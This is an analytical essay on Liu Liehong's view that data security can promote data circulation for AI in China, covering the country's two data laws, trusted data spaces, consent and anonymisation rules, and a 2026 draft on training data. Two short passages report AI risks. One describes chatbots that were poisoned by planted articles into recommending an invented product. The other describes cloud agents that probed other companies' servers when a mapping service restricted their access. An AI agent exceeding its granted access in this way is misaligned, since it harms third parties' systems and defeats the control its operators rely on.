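# Liu Liehong on data security and data circulation for AI

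## Liu Liehong, his agency and China's two data laws

Liu Liehong is the Chinese official who has run the National Data Administration (NDA) since July 2023. The NDA is a central government agency whose task is to get data shared, traded and used. Liu argues that artificial intelligence developers need far more data than they now receive, and that rules on data security should make it possible for them to receive it. He works within two data laws that China's legislature passed in 2021, one on data security in general and one on personal information. Other agencies enforce both laws.

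### From state electronics to the data agency

Liu spent the first part of his career in state-owned electronics. The World Economic Forum's profile *Liu Liehong* lists jobs at two research institutes, then as vice-president of China Electronics Technology Corporation and president of CCID, an industry research group. From 2008 he ran China Electronics Corporation, whose business includes semiconductors and information security. The biography in China Unicom's *Annual Report 2022* lists the same posts, as well as general manager of China Electronics Technology Group.

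He then moved into government. He was deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has the leading role in personal information protection and data exports, from July 2018 to June 2020, according to Fan's *Telecom veteran appointed nation's data bureau chief* (2023). He was then vice-minister of industry and information technology until August 2021, when he became chairman of China Unicom, a state telecoms operator. (The annual report dates the Unicom appointment to September 2021, probably because it refers to the company listed in Hong Kong and Fan to the parent group.) He left Unicom on 14 July 2023, according to Caixin's *China Appoints Telecom Boss to Head Newly Created Data Regulator* (2023), and the State Council, China's cabinet, announced his new post on 28 July.

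Liu therefore has firsthand experience of the security side. The consultancy Trivium China noted in *The National Data Administration just got its inaugural director* (2023) that he had held senior posts at both the CAC and the industry ministry, which it placed on different sides of data governance, with the CAC focused on security.

Liu's present agency has a narrower scope than his career has had. The government's website gov.cn reported the plan for the agency on 7 March 2023. It would develop the basic institutions for data, coordinate the sharing and use of data resources, and advance planning for the digital economy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning body, would administer it. Some of its functions would come from the NDRC and some from the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body that shares its staff and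 leadership with the CAC. The reform thus moved part of the work of developing data from the security regulator to the economic planners.

The NDA opened on 25 October 2023. It has vice-ministerial rank and five internal departments, according to Lingua Sinica's *National Data Administration of China*. An agency of that rank cannot give orders to a ministry. Liu's seat in the NDRC's Party leadership group, which Xinhua's *China's data industry more than doubles in market size during 2021-2025 period* (2025) gives as his other title, helps his own standing a little. Every task in the March 2023 announcement concerns building, coordinating or promoting, and none concerns inspecting or fining companies, so Caixin's headline was misleading in calling the NDA a "data regulator".

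### Why data should move

The NDA exists because Chinese policy counts data as a factor of production, an input to the economy like land, labour or capital. The legislature's explanation of the draft data security law, reprinted in the NPC Standing Committee's official Chinese text of the law (2021), traces this policy to the Fourth Plenum of the Party's 19th Central Committee in 2019. If data are an input, data sitting unused on a company's servers are wasted, like idle farmland, and the state has a reason to build a market that moves them to whoever can use them best. Such a market needs rules like those that markets for land and capital have long had. Ouyang Rihui, an economist whom Fan interviewed in 2023, listed some that were still missing: a classification of data resources, a way to confirm who has rights in them, and methods of pricing and valuing them.

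Data differs from land in one way that causes much of the security problem. Only one farmer can plough a field at a time, but any number of developers can train models on the same records. This makes sharing data unusually productive but also hard to undo, since a seller who has handed over a copy cannot be sure of getting it back.

"Data circulation" (数据流通) is the policy term for moving data from its holders to its users, whether by sharing, licensing, sale or other means. Holders need not hand over a copy. For example, a hospital could let a developer train a model on the hospital's machines and take away only the model. A policy document in *数据政策*, a collection kept by Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (SHEITC), sets four aims for data. Holders should be able to supply it, it should flow, users should use it well, and it should stay secure.

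AI developers have their own reasons to want this. They trained the first large language models mostly on text from the public web, which any competitor can also collect. Much useful data was never on the public web. A model that reads chest scans needs training scans with doctors' findings attached, which hospitals have. Manufacturers have the fault logs of their machines, and government bodies have records of land, traffic, weather and company registrations. These holders often have little reason to share their data. A company may fear helping a rival, a hospital may fear a leak, and both would have to pay staff to clean and label the records first.

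The legislature has given the demand some support. It amended the Cybersecurity Law, an older statute on network security, and added an article under which the state promotes training data resources and computing power for AI, as Jin (2026) reported in *Promoting the Healthy Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The amendment, which took effect on 1 January 2026, commits the state to this general aim but does not oblige any hospital or company to hand anything over.

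### What the two laws are for

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, passed the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), which has been in force since 1 September 2021. The aims in Article 1 include ensuring data security, promoting the development and use of data, and protecting both the rights of individuals and organisations and the sovereignty and security of the state. Article 7 commits the state to the "free flow of data in an orderly manner" and in accordance with the law. Under Article 19, the state should also foster a market for trading data. Much of this resembles Liu's own position.

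The definition of data security is the most useful passage for Liu's case. Article 3 defines it as taking necessary measures to ensure that data are "effectively protected and lawfully used", and having the capacity to keep them secure over time. Lawful use is therefore part of security. On a generous reading, data that nobody may use are not fully secure in the law's sense, and an official who blocks every transfer is failing at security as well as at growth. On a narrower reading, the definition requires only that any use that takes place be lawful. The narrower reading seems more natural, because the definition nowhere obliges a holder to put data to use. Even on that reading, safe and lawful use counts as an instance of data security, so Liu need not present it as an exception.

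Article 13 uses a phrase that recurs throughout Chinese data policy, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The state is to promote data security through the use of data and the growth of industry, and to safeguard that use and growth through data security. A larger data industry can improve security because it supports more companies that sell protection, testing and certification, all of which the law encourages in Articles 16 and 18. Security can help the industry grow because a holder who trusts that data will not leak has less reason to refuse to share it. Both effects are plausible, but Article 13 has no rule for a transfer that would be both profitable and dangerous.

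The legislature's explanation of the law suggests that it gave national security priority over the digital economy. It listed four reasons for passing the law. National security came first, with the statement that there is no national security without data security, and the digital economy came third.

The law's penalties also favor withholding data. DigiChina's *Translation* of the law (2021), from a Stanford University project, lists fines for holders who neglect protection duties, brokers who fail to check where data came from, and companies that unlawfully send important data abroad. Officials who supervise data security face discipline if they neglect it. No article punishes anyone for leaving useful data unused, so someone deciding whether to release a dataset risks a penalty under this law for releasing it improperly but not for refusing. Subsidies and official targets may encourage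 release, but they have to outweigh that risk.

The second law is the NPC Standing Committee's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in force since 1 November 2021. Like the first, it has two aims, which Article 1 gives as protecting people's rights in their information and "promoting reasonable use of personal information". It is stricter than the first law because it starts from the individual's rights. A company may handle personal information only for a stated purpose and on one of the grounds the law lists, such as consent. The main way to avoid these limits is to anonymise the information, which means processing it so that it cannot identify a person and the process cannot be reversed. Under Article 4, anonymised information is no longer personal information.

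China's legislature appears not to have amended either law since passing it. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page that tracks the statute's history, recorded no amendment up to August 2025. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan (2026) lists 34 bills for the year, and neither data law is among them. The plan leaves AI legislation at the research and drafting stage. The NPC Standing Committee's *Decision on Amending Fifteen Laws, Including the Emergency Response Law* (2026), dated 6 November, amended neither data law. Any changes Liu's agency has made since 2023 have come through policy rather than amendments to these laws.

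### How the law grades data

Duties under the Data Security Law depend on the kind of data. Article 21 grades data by how much they matter to economic and social development and how much harm would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused them. The two named grades are "important data", whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest, and "core data", which concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. The state manages core data even more strictly than important data.

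Article 21 leaves it to regions, ministries and sector regulators to draw up catalogues of important data for their own fields. Articles 27 and 30, in DigiChina's translation, require a handler of important data to name a person and an office responsible for security, assess the risks periodically and send the assessment to the authorities. An organisation that neglects these duties can be fined between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million yuan if it refuses to correct the fault or a serious leak results. Violations involving core data can bring fines of up to 10 million yuan and criminal charges.

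Grading can help data circulate if the catalogues are short and clear, because most data then fall outside them and can move under ordinary duties. But if the catalogues are long or vague, a careful holder will treat doubtful data as important and withhold them.

Suppose a hospital wants to license chest scans to an AI company. The scans relate to identifiable patients, so the Personal Information Protection Law applies unless the hospital can truly anonymise them. Even anonymised scans remain "data" under the Data Security Law, which covers any record of information in any form. The hospital must therefore check whether a catalogue for its sector or region includes such scans. If one does, the extra duties apply. If the hospital sells through a broker, Article 33 obliges the broker to ask where the scans came from, check who both parties are and keep a record. The NDA may well want the deal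 to happen, but other bodies judge whether it was lawful.

### Who decides

Under Article 5 of the Data Security Law, the central leading authority for national security sets the overall strategy and runs a coordination mechanism, which oversees the drafting of the important-data catalogues. Article 6 gives day-to-day supervision to the departments in charge of each sector, such as health, finance and transport. The police and the state security organs supervise within their own remits, and the CAC coordinates the security of network data. The law predates the NDA by two years and does not name it.

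Later rules have followed this pattern. In June 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, but not the NDA, issued the *Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026, translated by Sinocism). Two months later the CAC alone published draft rules for organisations that handle the personal information of more than 10 million people, according to USITO (2026), a trade group for American technology companies in China. Cyberspace authorities also punish individual companies. Jin describes a Beijing developer whose app, even when not in use, recorded which other apps people installed and removed. The authorities ordered the developer to correct this, issued a warning and fined it.

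The NDA works through policy, such as its draft opinions on data rules for AI, open for comment from 26 November to 6 December 2026. It can use such opinions to tell officials what to encourage and to settle points that the statutes leave open, but not to release a company from a duty in either law. When Liu says that security should serve circulation, he speaks for the part of the system that promotes data use, and a company could not defend itself before the CAC by relying on his words alone.

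The division is not strict, since the industry ministry both promotes its industries and supervises their data security. Like Liu, the security regulators are officially committed to both using and protecting data. Article 3 of the State Council's *Regulations on Network Data Security Management* calls for coordinating the two. Where the two sides disagree, it is about how to weigh these goals.

The promoting side gained a large company on 20 October 2026, when the government inaugurated China National Data Group, a centrally administered state enterprise for developing data resources and supporting AI. Its general manager is Chen Ronghui, formerly one of Liu's deputies at the NDA, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026).

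## How Liu connects security with circulation

Liu mostly answers the question of what should happen when development and security conflict by saying that they need not, because good security increases data circulation. He has made this argument in parts, across short speeches that are mainly about growth.

### The speeches, 2024 to 2026

Liu spoke in March 2024 at the China Development Forum, an annual Beijing conference for officials and business leaders. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary (2024), he promised to remove institutional obstacles to the lawful and efficient circulation of data. He backed federated learning and secure multi-party computation, two techniques for computing on data without pooling them. He also called for "positive interaction" (良性互动) between development and security. On that point, he discussed only opening up and sending data abroad,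 and he praised rule changes that made data exports easier.

At the same forum in March 2025, Liu described algorithms, computing power and data as the "innovation triangle" behind AI. According to the foundation's summary for 2025, he called a sustained supply of good data AI's "inexhaustible driving force" (不竭动力). He presented security governance and technical innovation as two sides of AI's development. He also promised better rules on data security and more trusted data spaces, which are shared systems where parties use one another's data under agreed and technically enforced conditions. The other speaker in his session, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, argued that AI systems are unpredictable agents that nobody should fully trust, and that developers rush because they fear their rivals. Liu's measures secure the data that go into AI and would do little to address Harari's concerns.

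Liu was more specific about risks on 23 March 2026. Ji's *China vows stricter AI safeguards as OpenClaw sparks security fears* reported that he named copyright disputes over training data and AI output, and data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. In response, Liu said, the government was building a framework of data property rights that would define rights and responsibilities, along with joint safeguards for data, technology and networks. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, should follow the principles of "least privilege, proactive defence and continuous auditing". This means an agent should have only the access its task requires, defenders should act before an attack succeeds, and someone should keep checking what the agent has done.

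Property rights work well for copyright problems because they can settle who may license a text, but they don't prevent data poisoning. In *守住数据安全底线，推动人工智能有序发展*, the legal scholars Chen Bing and Wang Bingjiao (2026) describe a demonstration on Chinese state television in which a marketing firm invented a smart wristband and posted more than ten articles praising it. Within two hours, several leading chatbots were recommending the product. The firm had the rights to its own articles, so only checking whether they were true would have helped.

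Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China's AI surge* (2026) called the tone of the speech upbeat. Liu predicted that China's AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by the end of 2030, according to a report of the forum carried by World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation. The next day he told a press conference that China had built more than 100,000 high-quality datasets by the end of 2025, totalling over 890 petabytes, as 人民日报 (2026), the Party's newspaper, reported. That figure counts all datasets built, including any that never leave their makers, which may train good models but add nothing to circulation.

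In a speech on 3 July 2026, covered by Zhang Rui (2026) for National Business Daily, Liu turned to practical obstacles: scattered data, data that may not leave their holder's systems (数据不出域) and mismatched standards. He said basic solutions to all three had already emerged in practice. He went into most detail on standards, saying that making every department, industry and company store data in one format would be very expensive and often unrealistic. He preferred to leave the formats alone and attach machine-readable descriptions of what the data mean, so that one hospital's "BP" column and another's "blood pressure" column could feed the same model.

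On scattered data, the agency's summary of Liu's remarks, published by Yicai (2026), mentions AI agents that call on separate systems. This is in tension with least privilege, because an agent that gathers data from many systems needs access to all of them. Chen and Wang describe agents running on Tencent's cloud whose only task was to look up directions to a park. When a mapping service restricted their access, the agents collected more geographic data than they needed and probed for ways into other companies' servers.

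A week later Liu chaired a meeting with security companies and research institutes. In its summary, again in Yicai, the agency wrote of using high-level security to guarantee high-quality development (以高水平安全保障高质量发展). The phrase is the agency's rather than a quotation from Liu, but it is a good statement of his position that security is a means to development.

### The argument, premise by premise

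These speeches suggest the following argument.

1. AI needs a steady supply of good data. Liu states this outright.
2. Holders withhold data when their duties and liability are unclear. This is a reconstruction. Liu speaks of institutional obstacles and promises clearer responsibilities, which would make little sense if he did not believe it.
3. Clear rights and technical safeguards lower the holders' risk. Liu states most of this, since he promises both and says that trusted data spaces make circulation safe and trustworthy.
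4. Better security can therefore increase data circulation. This is also a reconstruction, from phrases such as "positive interaction".

The easiest of Liu's premises to accept is that AI needs data. In his March 2026 speech, he argued that this is because AI is moving from general models to models for particular industries, which need data from those industries. Synthetic data, which a program generates, is a partial substitute. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *数据要素发展报告（2025年）* (2025) notes that it can fill some gaps left by physical limits, ethical constraints or security rules. But someone still has to check synthetic scans, for example, against real ones.

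CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, also supports the premise that data holders are reluctant to share. It blames this reluctance on unclear ownership rules, incentives and compliance boundaries. Clearer laws would help with ownership and compliance but would not by themselves give anyone a reason to share. CAICT adds that preparing data takes a long time to produce benefits, and that many companies do not know where data could improve their business.

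A good deal of data also moves under the present rules. CAICT cites an NDA estimate that Chinese data trades totaled more than 160 billion yuan in 2024, of which exchanges handled or recorded only about 30 billion. Most of the rest were private deals, often in established fields such as credit checks. Banks began writing rules for buying outside data around 2016, and careful buyers now ask sellers to prove that the data came from a lawful source. Unclear duties probably do more to hold back newer kinds of sharing, such as licensing hospital scans to AI companies, where neither side has an established practice to follow.

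Whether safeguards persuade a data holder to share depends on what they cost. In an invented example, an AI company offers a hospital 1 million yuan to use its scans, which would cost 400,000 to prepare. The hospital sees a 5% chance of a leak that would cost it 20 million, an expected loss of 1 million. It refuses because the deal would lose it 400,000 yuan on average. If a trusted data space cut the chance of a leak to 1% for a fee of 300,000, the expected loss from a leak would fall to 200,000. The hospital would then gain 100,000 on average and might well agree. If the fee were 500,000, it would refuse again, although its data would be just as safe.

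The conclusion that security can increase circulation holds where fear of a leak or a penalty stops a holder from sharing data, and where the safeguard costs less than the loss the holder fears. Better security doesn't remove the obstacle when a company refuses to share because the buyer is a rival. Some security measures, such as a ban on sharing a class of data, are meant to reduce circulation.

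### How to use data without receiving a copy

Trusted data spaces are the most concrete part of Liu's case, because they deal with data that must stay with its holder. According to CAICT, such a space combines identity management, data identifiers, digital contracts and controls on how the data is used. A hospital and an AI company, for example, could use one.

1. Both register, and the operator of the space checks who they are.
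2. The hospital describes its scans in a catalogue. The scans themselves stay on its servers.
3. The two agree a digital contract, which sets out in machine-readable form who may run which program, for what purpose and how often, and which results may leave.
4. The company sends its training program to a sealed computing environment at the hospital. Software there checks each request against the contract and blocks anything outside it.
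5. The program trains on the scans. Only the permitted results, such as the finished model, go back to the company.
6. The space keeps a log that an auditor can inspect.

Privacy-preserving computation can add protection when several data holders take part. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own scans and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator, which averages them. In secure multi-party computation, the parties split their numbers into pieces that are meaningless on their own. Suppose one hospital has 120 patients with a rare disease and another has 80, and neither wants to disclose its figure. The first splits 120 into 500 and −380, and the second splits 80 into −150 and 230. One server adds 500 and −150 to get 350, and another adds −380 and 230 to get −150. The two results add up to 200, the correct total, but neither server has seen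 either hospital's figure. Real systems choose the pieces so that each one looks random. The method fails if the two servers secretly share what they received.

These techniques control copying, but the permitted results may themselves reveal protected information. For example, a researcher who is allowed to count the patients with HIV in a ward, and then to count again without one named patient, can subtract to learn whether that patient has HIV. A trained model can also memorise parts of its training data, which then leave the space with it. Chen and Wang call models a new point at which holders lose control, because the data turn into statistical knowledge inside the model and it becomes much harder to honour a person's right to have them deleted. They also warn that AI can re-identify people in data stripped of names, and that buyers may reuse data beyond what the holder authorised. A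 contract can forbid such reuse, but the space provides no way to monitor what a company does with a model after it leaves.

A trusted data space also does not fix problems already in the data. If a hospital collected scans unlawfully, they remain unlawful. If a participant in federated learning sends in poisoned model updates, the coordinator cannot check the underlying records, because the method is designed to hide them. Contractors are another weak point. Chen and Wang cite Mercor, a firm that labels data for leading AI companies. Attackers took four terabytes of training material and user information from the firm, and the data was later put up for auction on the dark web. A trusted data space would have prevented this only if the labellers had also worked inside it.

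The government plans to build such systems nationwide. NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), co-written with the NDA and the industry ministry, schedules trials of rival technical approaches for 2024 to 2026 and large-scale construction for 2027 and 2028, with the main structure due to be in place in 2029. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the guidelines, says the scheme would make most of China's public data, data disclosed by companies and personal data findable and usable through a single catalogue, but that the guidelines do not identify the ministries that would implement and enforce it. This is a serious gap in a system meant to create trust, because a data holder would want to know whom to call after a breach.

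### The January 2025 plan

The government's main policy on this subject is an implementation plan that the NDRC, the NDA and other departments issued in January 2025 on security governance in data circulation. A notice from the NDA's general office lists its seven tasks:

- clear security rules for circulating company data
- stronger security management for public data
- better protection for personal data in circulation
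- a clearer division of responsibility for security
- wider use of security technology
- a larger supply of security services
- prevention of data misuse

The plan follows the same reasoning as Liu's speeches. Clear rules and division of responsibility are meant to reduce data holders' uncertainty, while technology and services are meant to reduce the risk of leaks. State media emphasized different goals. China Daily's *China to increase data security market size* (2025) quoted experts who expected the plan to release the value of data and bring business to security companies. Global Times' *China unveils action plan to combat illegal data collection and sales* (2025) presented it as a campaign against wrongdoing. The two goals are compatible, since a buyer who can get data cheaply from a thief has less reason to pay a lawful seller. CAICT reports that China's black market in personal information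 persists, and that staff at companies and public institutions have repeatedly stolen and sold records they could access.

The plan also calls for model cases, and the NDA's notice invited companies to submit them. Each case had to be complete and to have produced some economic or social benefit, and the applicant needed a clean safety record for the past three years. These conditions are sensible for finding examples to copy, but they also ensure that the collection will contain almost no failures, so a hospital cannot use it to learn how often such arrangements go wrong.

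### Beijing's shared scans

Liu likes to cite successful local examples as evidence, and in July 2026 he cited Beijing's sharing of medical images. Zhang reports that the city built a cloud platform where its larger hospitals (second grade and above) share images, so patients no longer carry films from one hospital to the next. Liu said Beijing had saved more than 150 million yuan on printing film in 2025 and would save more in 2026. He also credited the city with linking every stage of medical data circulation, from collecting the data and confirming rights in them to trading, sharing the income and governing security.

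The platform is good evidence that hospitals can share sensitive data on a large scale and that patients benefit. The saving on film probably understates the gain, since it leaves out repeat scans that doctors no longer need to order. But it also appears to leave out the cost of building and running the platform.

The example is much weaker as evidence about security, because the savings on film would be the same however many people had looked at scans improperly. Judging security would require the number of leaks and improper searches, ideally compared with the number of times doctors opened an image. The savings also don't show that safeguards persuaded the hospitals to join. A city government can remove the barrier by telling public hospitals to connect, without changing anyone's view of the risk.

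Using scans to train AI goes a step further than sharing them between hospitals. A patient who goes to a second hospital wants the doctor there to see the scan and use it for treatment. An AI company would use the same scan for its own product, and the patient may never know. Figures from Beijing would be more useful for Liu's argument if they showed how many developers trained models on the images, how long approval took, and how many hospitals agreed once safeguards were in place.

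### Blame, cost and people outside the deal

Many Chinese commentators agree with Liu. Li Yuanbo, Wang Mengyu and Qiu Junping, in *数据安全保障新质生产力发展*, call data security the precondition for the high-technology growth that the Party wants. In *Policy push to aid in data utilization* (China Daily, 2025), Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences says that clearly defined rights make companies more confident about using data. Both claims are plausible, but Li and colleagues offer a theoretical model and Wang offers an opinion, so neither measures how much data sharing has increased.

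TC260, the body that writes China's cybersecurity standards, takes a similar position on AI. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), drawn up under the CAC's guidance, gives development and security equal weight, but also calls innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the starting point and goal. When the two conflict, an official could cite the framework in support of either.

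The most practical objection is that the data laws penalise careless release of data but not refusal to share it. In the invented example above, the hospital would earn 100,000 yuan on average, but the manager who signs the contract would get none of it and could lose a career over a leak. CAICT says that policies promise to tolerate honest mistakes but have done little to reassure anyone because they lack detailed rules. It proposes publishing a list of forbidden data and forms of business, and allowing everything else. There would be no penalty for a first breach that arises from innovation if the offender corrects it in time. People who met set technical standards would also escape punishment, since no safeguard is foolproof.

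This is the best available reply, and Liu's argument needs something like it, but the NDA cannot grant the exemption on its own. An exemption also does nothing for the patient whose scans leaked, so it should remove the punishment but not the duty to pay compensation. Rewards for sharing can help too. Many local governments already count opening public data in their performance reviews, and CAICT reports that 243 provincial and city governments had open-data platforms by July 2024. However, officials may meet such targets by publishing data that nobody wants.

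Cost is the next difficulty. China Daily's experts welcomed new business for security companies, but data holders have to pay for those services. Liu rejected uniform data formats because they would cost too much, and safeguards should be judged the same way. He would probably reply that shared infrastructure spreads the cost, so a small clinic need not build its own trusted data space. That may prove right once the technology settles. For now, CAICT counts six technical approaches under trial in 18 cities, and an early buyer may end up with a system that does not connect to the one that becomes standard.

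The deepest objection is that the person in the scan is often neither a buyer nor a seller in the market. Hong Yanqing, a scholar at Beijing Institute of Technology, set out a wider view in May 2023, two months before Liu's appointment. His slides, *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展* (2023), list three groups of core values in China's data policy: development and use, security and protection, and competition abroad. For AI, Hong adds protecting people's expectations of privacy, treating them fairly and keeping them from manipulation. A trusted data space does little for fairness. An insurer could train a model inside one without leaking any records, then use it to charge sick people more.

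Liu can reply that he has promised to protect everyone's lawful rights, and that the Personal Information Protection Law applies whatever the market does. But if only that law protects individuals, the argument that security helps circulation gives no reason to think they are safe, only that data holders may feel safer. Xu Huageng (2026), in *面向人工智能的数据信托体系构建*, proposes a data trust, in which an independent third party manages data and owes duties of loyalty and care like those of a trustee. This could give the patient a representative in the deal if the patient is the beneficiary. If the trust exists to earn money for the hospital, the trustee owes its loyalty to the hospital.

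## Personal information and the rules for using data in AI training

The Personal Information Protection Law requires any company that handles the information of the patient in the scan to have a lawful reason, a protection that Liu's argument lacks. The law defines handling broadly, so a developer who downloads patient records is handling personal information even before training begins. The NDA's draft rules of November 2026 leave these duties in place and mainly cover what companies that buy and sell data may expect of one another.

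### What the law asks of a developer

Article 13, in DigiChina's translation, lists seven grounds for handling personal information. Consent is the main one, and the others include carrying out a contract with the person, managing staff under lawful labour rules, and using information that is already public. European law adds a broader ground, the company's own "legitimate interests". The political scientist Lin Tao (2025) notes in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究* that European companies usually rely on this ground when they collect data, although regulators interpret it strictly. China's law has no equivalent, so a developer who wants private records for training will usually need consent.

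That consent covers only a stated purpose, so a patient who agreed to a chest scan for diagnosis has not agreed to let an AI company train on it. Article 6 requires the purpose to be clear and reasonable, and limits collection to the minimum needed for that purpose. If the purpose changes, Article 14 requires the company to ask for consent again. Under Article 23, a holder that passes personal information to another company must also tell each person the recipient's identity and purpose, and obtain "separate consent", meaning agreement to that specific transfer rather than to general terms.

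Scans are subject to further rules because Article 28 classes medical information as sensitive, along with biometric data, financial accounts, records of a person's movements and anything about children under 14. A company may handle such information only for a specific purpose, when truly necessary, and under strict protection. Article 29 also requires separate consent.

These rules are hard to follow on the scale that AI needs. Suppose a hospital has scans from 100,000 past patients, can still reach 60% of them, and half of those agree. The developer gets scans from 30,000 patients, and people who are still alive and living at the same address are over-represented. A model trained on these scans may do worse on the kinds of patients who are missing.

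The rules are looser for information that is already public. Article 27 allows companies to handle it within a reasonable scope unless the person has clearly refused, but they need consent if this would have a major effect on the person. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court applied this rule to AI training in an opinion that guides lower courts. Under the opinion, judges should consider how sensitive the information is, whether the model needs it, and what use people could have expected when they published it.

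In *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, the lawyer You Yunting (2026) thinks this makes it fairly safe to train on names, published CVs and public posts, but does not settle how to treat faces and voices. On a strict reading, they are biometric data and always need separate consent. On a looser reading, an ordinary photograph becomes sensitive only when it is used to identify a person, as at a face-recognition gate. He believes that the court prefers the looser reading but could not adopt it openly because of the statute. He expects developers to continue keeping their training data secret.

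### Why anonymisation is hard to establish

Anonymisation could avoid the consent problem because anonymised information falls outside the law, but Article 73 sets a high standard for it. The article distinguishes anonymisation from de-identification, which only prevents someone from identifying a person without additional information, so de-identified records are still personal information. In August 2026 the CAC's draft rules for large data handlers listed both techniques among their protective measures, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Boom Raises the Stakes for Personal Data Protection* (2026).

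A hypothetical factory shows why the distinction matters. It has 40 machines and three shifts, with one operator per machine per shift. Its logs record the temperature and vibration of each machine every minute. The factory deletes all names before it shares the logs. But anyone with the staff rota can look up who was at machine 17 at 3 a.m. on a given day, and use the logs to see how long that person left it idle. The logs are only de-identified, because the rota is the kind of additional information the definition refers to.

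The factory could make the logs less detailed, so that nobody could use the rota to identify operators. If it had ten machines of one type and reported only their weekly average, each figure would cover 30 operators. But a developer who wants to predict breakdowns needs the minute-by-minute vibration of a single machine, and anyone with the rota could match that data to the person operating it.

Anonymisation causes even more problems with images and video. Lin points out that it lowers their quality and weakens the models trained on them, particularly for self-driving cars and robots. For example, a car may need to see which way a pedestrian is looking to predict whether she will step into the road, and blurring her face removes that information. Automatic tools also miss unusual cases, such as a face in a shop window, so someone has to check the results by hand, which small companies often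 cannot afford.

It is also unclear how hard re-identification must be for data to count as anonymised. Lin's definition can be met either if nobody could ever recover the identity by any means or if doing so would be enormously expensive. Almost no rich dataset passes the first test, since nobody can know what other data will turn up later. The cost test is more workable, but its results will change as AI makes matching cheaper. Lin complained in 2025 that China had no clear technical standard. A company that wrongly judges its data to be anonymised loses the exemption for the whole dataset.

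### From the June seminar to the November draft

Liu's agency took up the rules for training data in June 2026, when Liu chaired a seminar on "improving data-related rules to empower AI innovation" on 4 June, according to Securities Times (2026). Participants included representatives of DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, and experts from several universities, a publisher and a centre for satellite data. They agreed to coordinate development and security and to adapt the rules to AI's needs "with greater force". The published list of participants is incomplete and includes no consumer group or personal information regulator. It includes Capital Medical University, and two days before the seminar Liu had visited one of the university's hospitals to discuss the use of health data.

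On 8 June the NDA issued its plan for industrial datasets, which are collections of data from fields such as manufacturing, farming and health care that developers can use directly to train models. MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026) called it the first national blueprint for AI-focused data development. The agency wants the key fields to have datasets that have proved useful in practice by the end of 2028.

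The final plan is more cautious than the April draft. The draft, which Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright" and to explore "a flexible regulatory system" for the training stage. The corresponding passage of the final plan, as Securities Times quoted it, contains neither phrase. It promises better rules on training data, the "orderly" use of copyrighted works, and clearer ways to license data and share the income. This moves the emphasis from exceptions for developers towards permission and payment. The drafters of the Supreme People's Court's September opinion deliberately left out fair use of training data because they saw no consensus, according to *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*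 (2026) in the court's newspaper.

The NDA then published the November 2026 draft, which has almost the same title as the June seminar. The agency's general office prepared the draft, and Xinhua attributed it only to the agency. Liu does not appear to have commented on it publicly, though one of its twelve points closely follows his July speech on mismatched standards and scattered data. It is reasonable to infer that he supports the draft, but its wording on liability and personal information is the agency's. Specialists do not appear to have published assessments of it yet, perhaps because the agency allowed only eleven days for comment.

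### Who may train on what

The draft starts from three data property rights: to hold data, to use them, and to supply them to others. Under point 1, a company with the right to use data may train AI on them, and a company with the right to supply data may do so for training. Both must have obtained their rights lawfully and must respect the law, their contracts and other people's rights.

These rights come from a policy that the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in December 2022, not from a statute. The legal scholar Zhang Xinbao (2023) explains in *产权结构性分置下的数据权利配置* that the policy splits them because several parties may have a fair claim to the same data, and a single owner could shut the others out. For personal information, Zhang would give the property interest to the company that processed it, while the individual keeps the personal interest. On this view, a company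 can own a dataset in the commercial sense and still have no right to use the information about people in it.

In its opinion, the Supreme People's Court already tells judges to protect AI developers' interests in data they obtained lawfully, in wording close to the draft's. People's Daily Online (2026) gives the example of a company that spent almost three years recording speech and then found part of its collection on another firm's website, free for registered users to download. The company may have a good claim against the firm, but that would not show that the people it recorded had agreed to the use of their speech in AI training.

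Point 4 is the draft's most useful rule for developers. If a contract does not mention what the data are for, the buyer may use them for AI training, or supply them to others for training, as long as this breaks no law and infringes nobody's rights. Many older contracts probably fall into this group, because the parties were not thinking about AI when they signed. Sellers who want to keep their data out of models will have to write that into the contract. Letting the buyer supply the data to others may go too far, because it seems to give away the right to supply data, which point 1 treats as separate.

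Under point 5, by contrast, a contractor that processes data for a client has no right to the data unless the law or the contract gives it one, and it needs the client's clear permission to train AI on them. A labelling company, for example, can't train its own model on a hospital's scans without the hospital's permission. Under point 2, businesses that use smart equipment or cloud services may obtain a copy of the data they generate and use it for AI, while the service provider needs their explicit authorisation to do the same.

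### Who carries the blame

Three other rules deal with what happens when something goes wrong.

- **Registration certificates.** A company can register its data property rights. Point 9 proposes to explore treating the certificate as an important factor in deciding whether a buyer took reasonable care, and whether to reduce its civil or administrative liability.
- **Reasonable measures.** Point 7 requires AI companies to guard against harmful output, including output that violates privacy, and to handle complaints. A company that followed the law and took reasonable measures can cite this to reduce or avoid liability.
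- **Rights in the model.** If a company has already built a model and later learns that the data broke the rules, point 9 lets it keep its rights in the model. It must still accept its legal responsibility and comply with the law.

These rules give developers limited protection. A certificate is one factor among others, and the agency has promised only to explore its use. The rule on reasonable measures covers what a model produces, so it would not excuse a developer for training on unlawful records.

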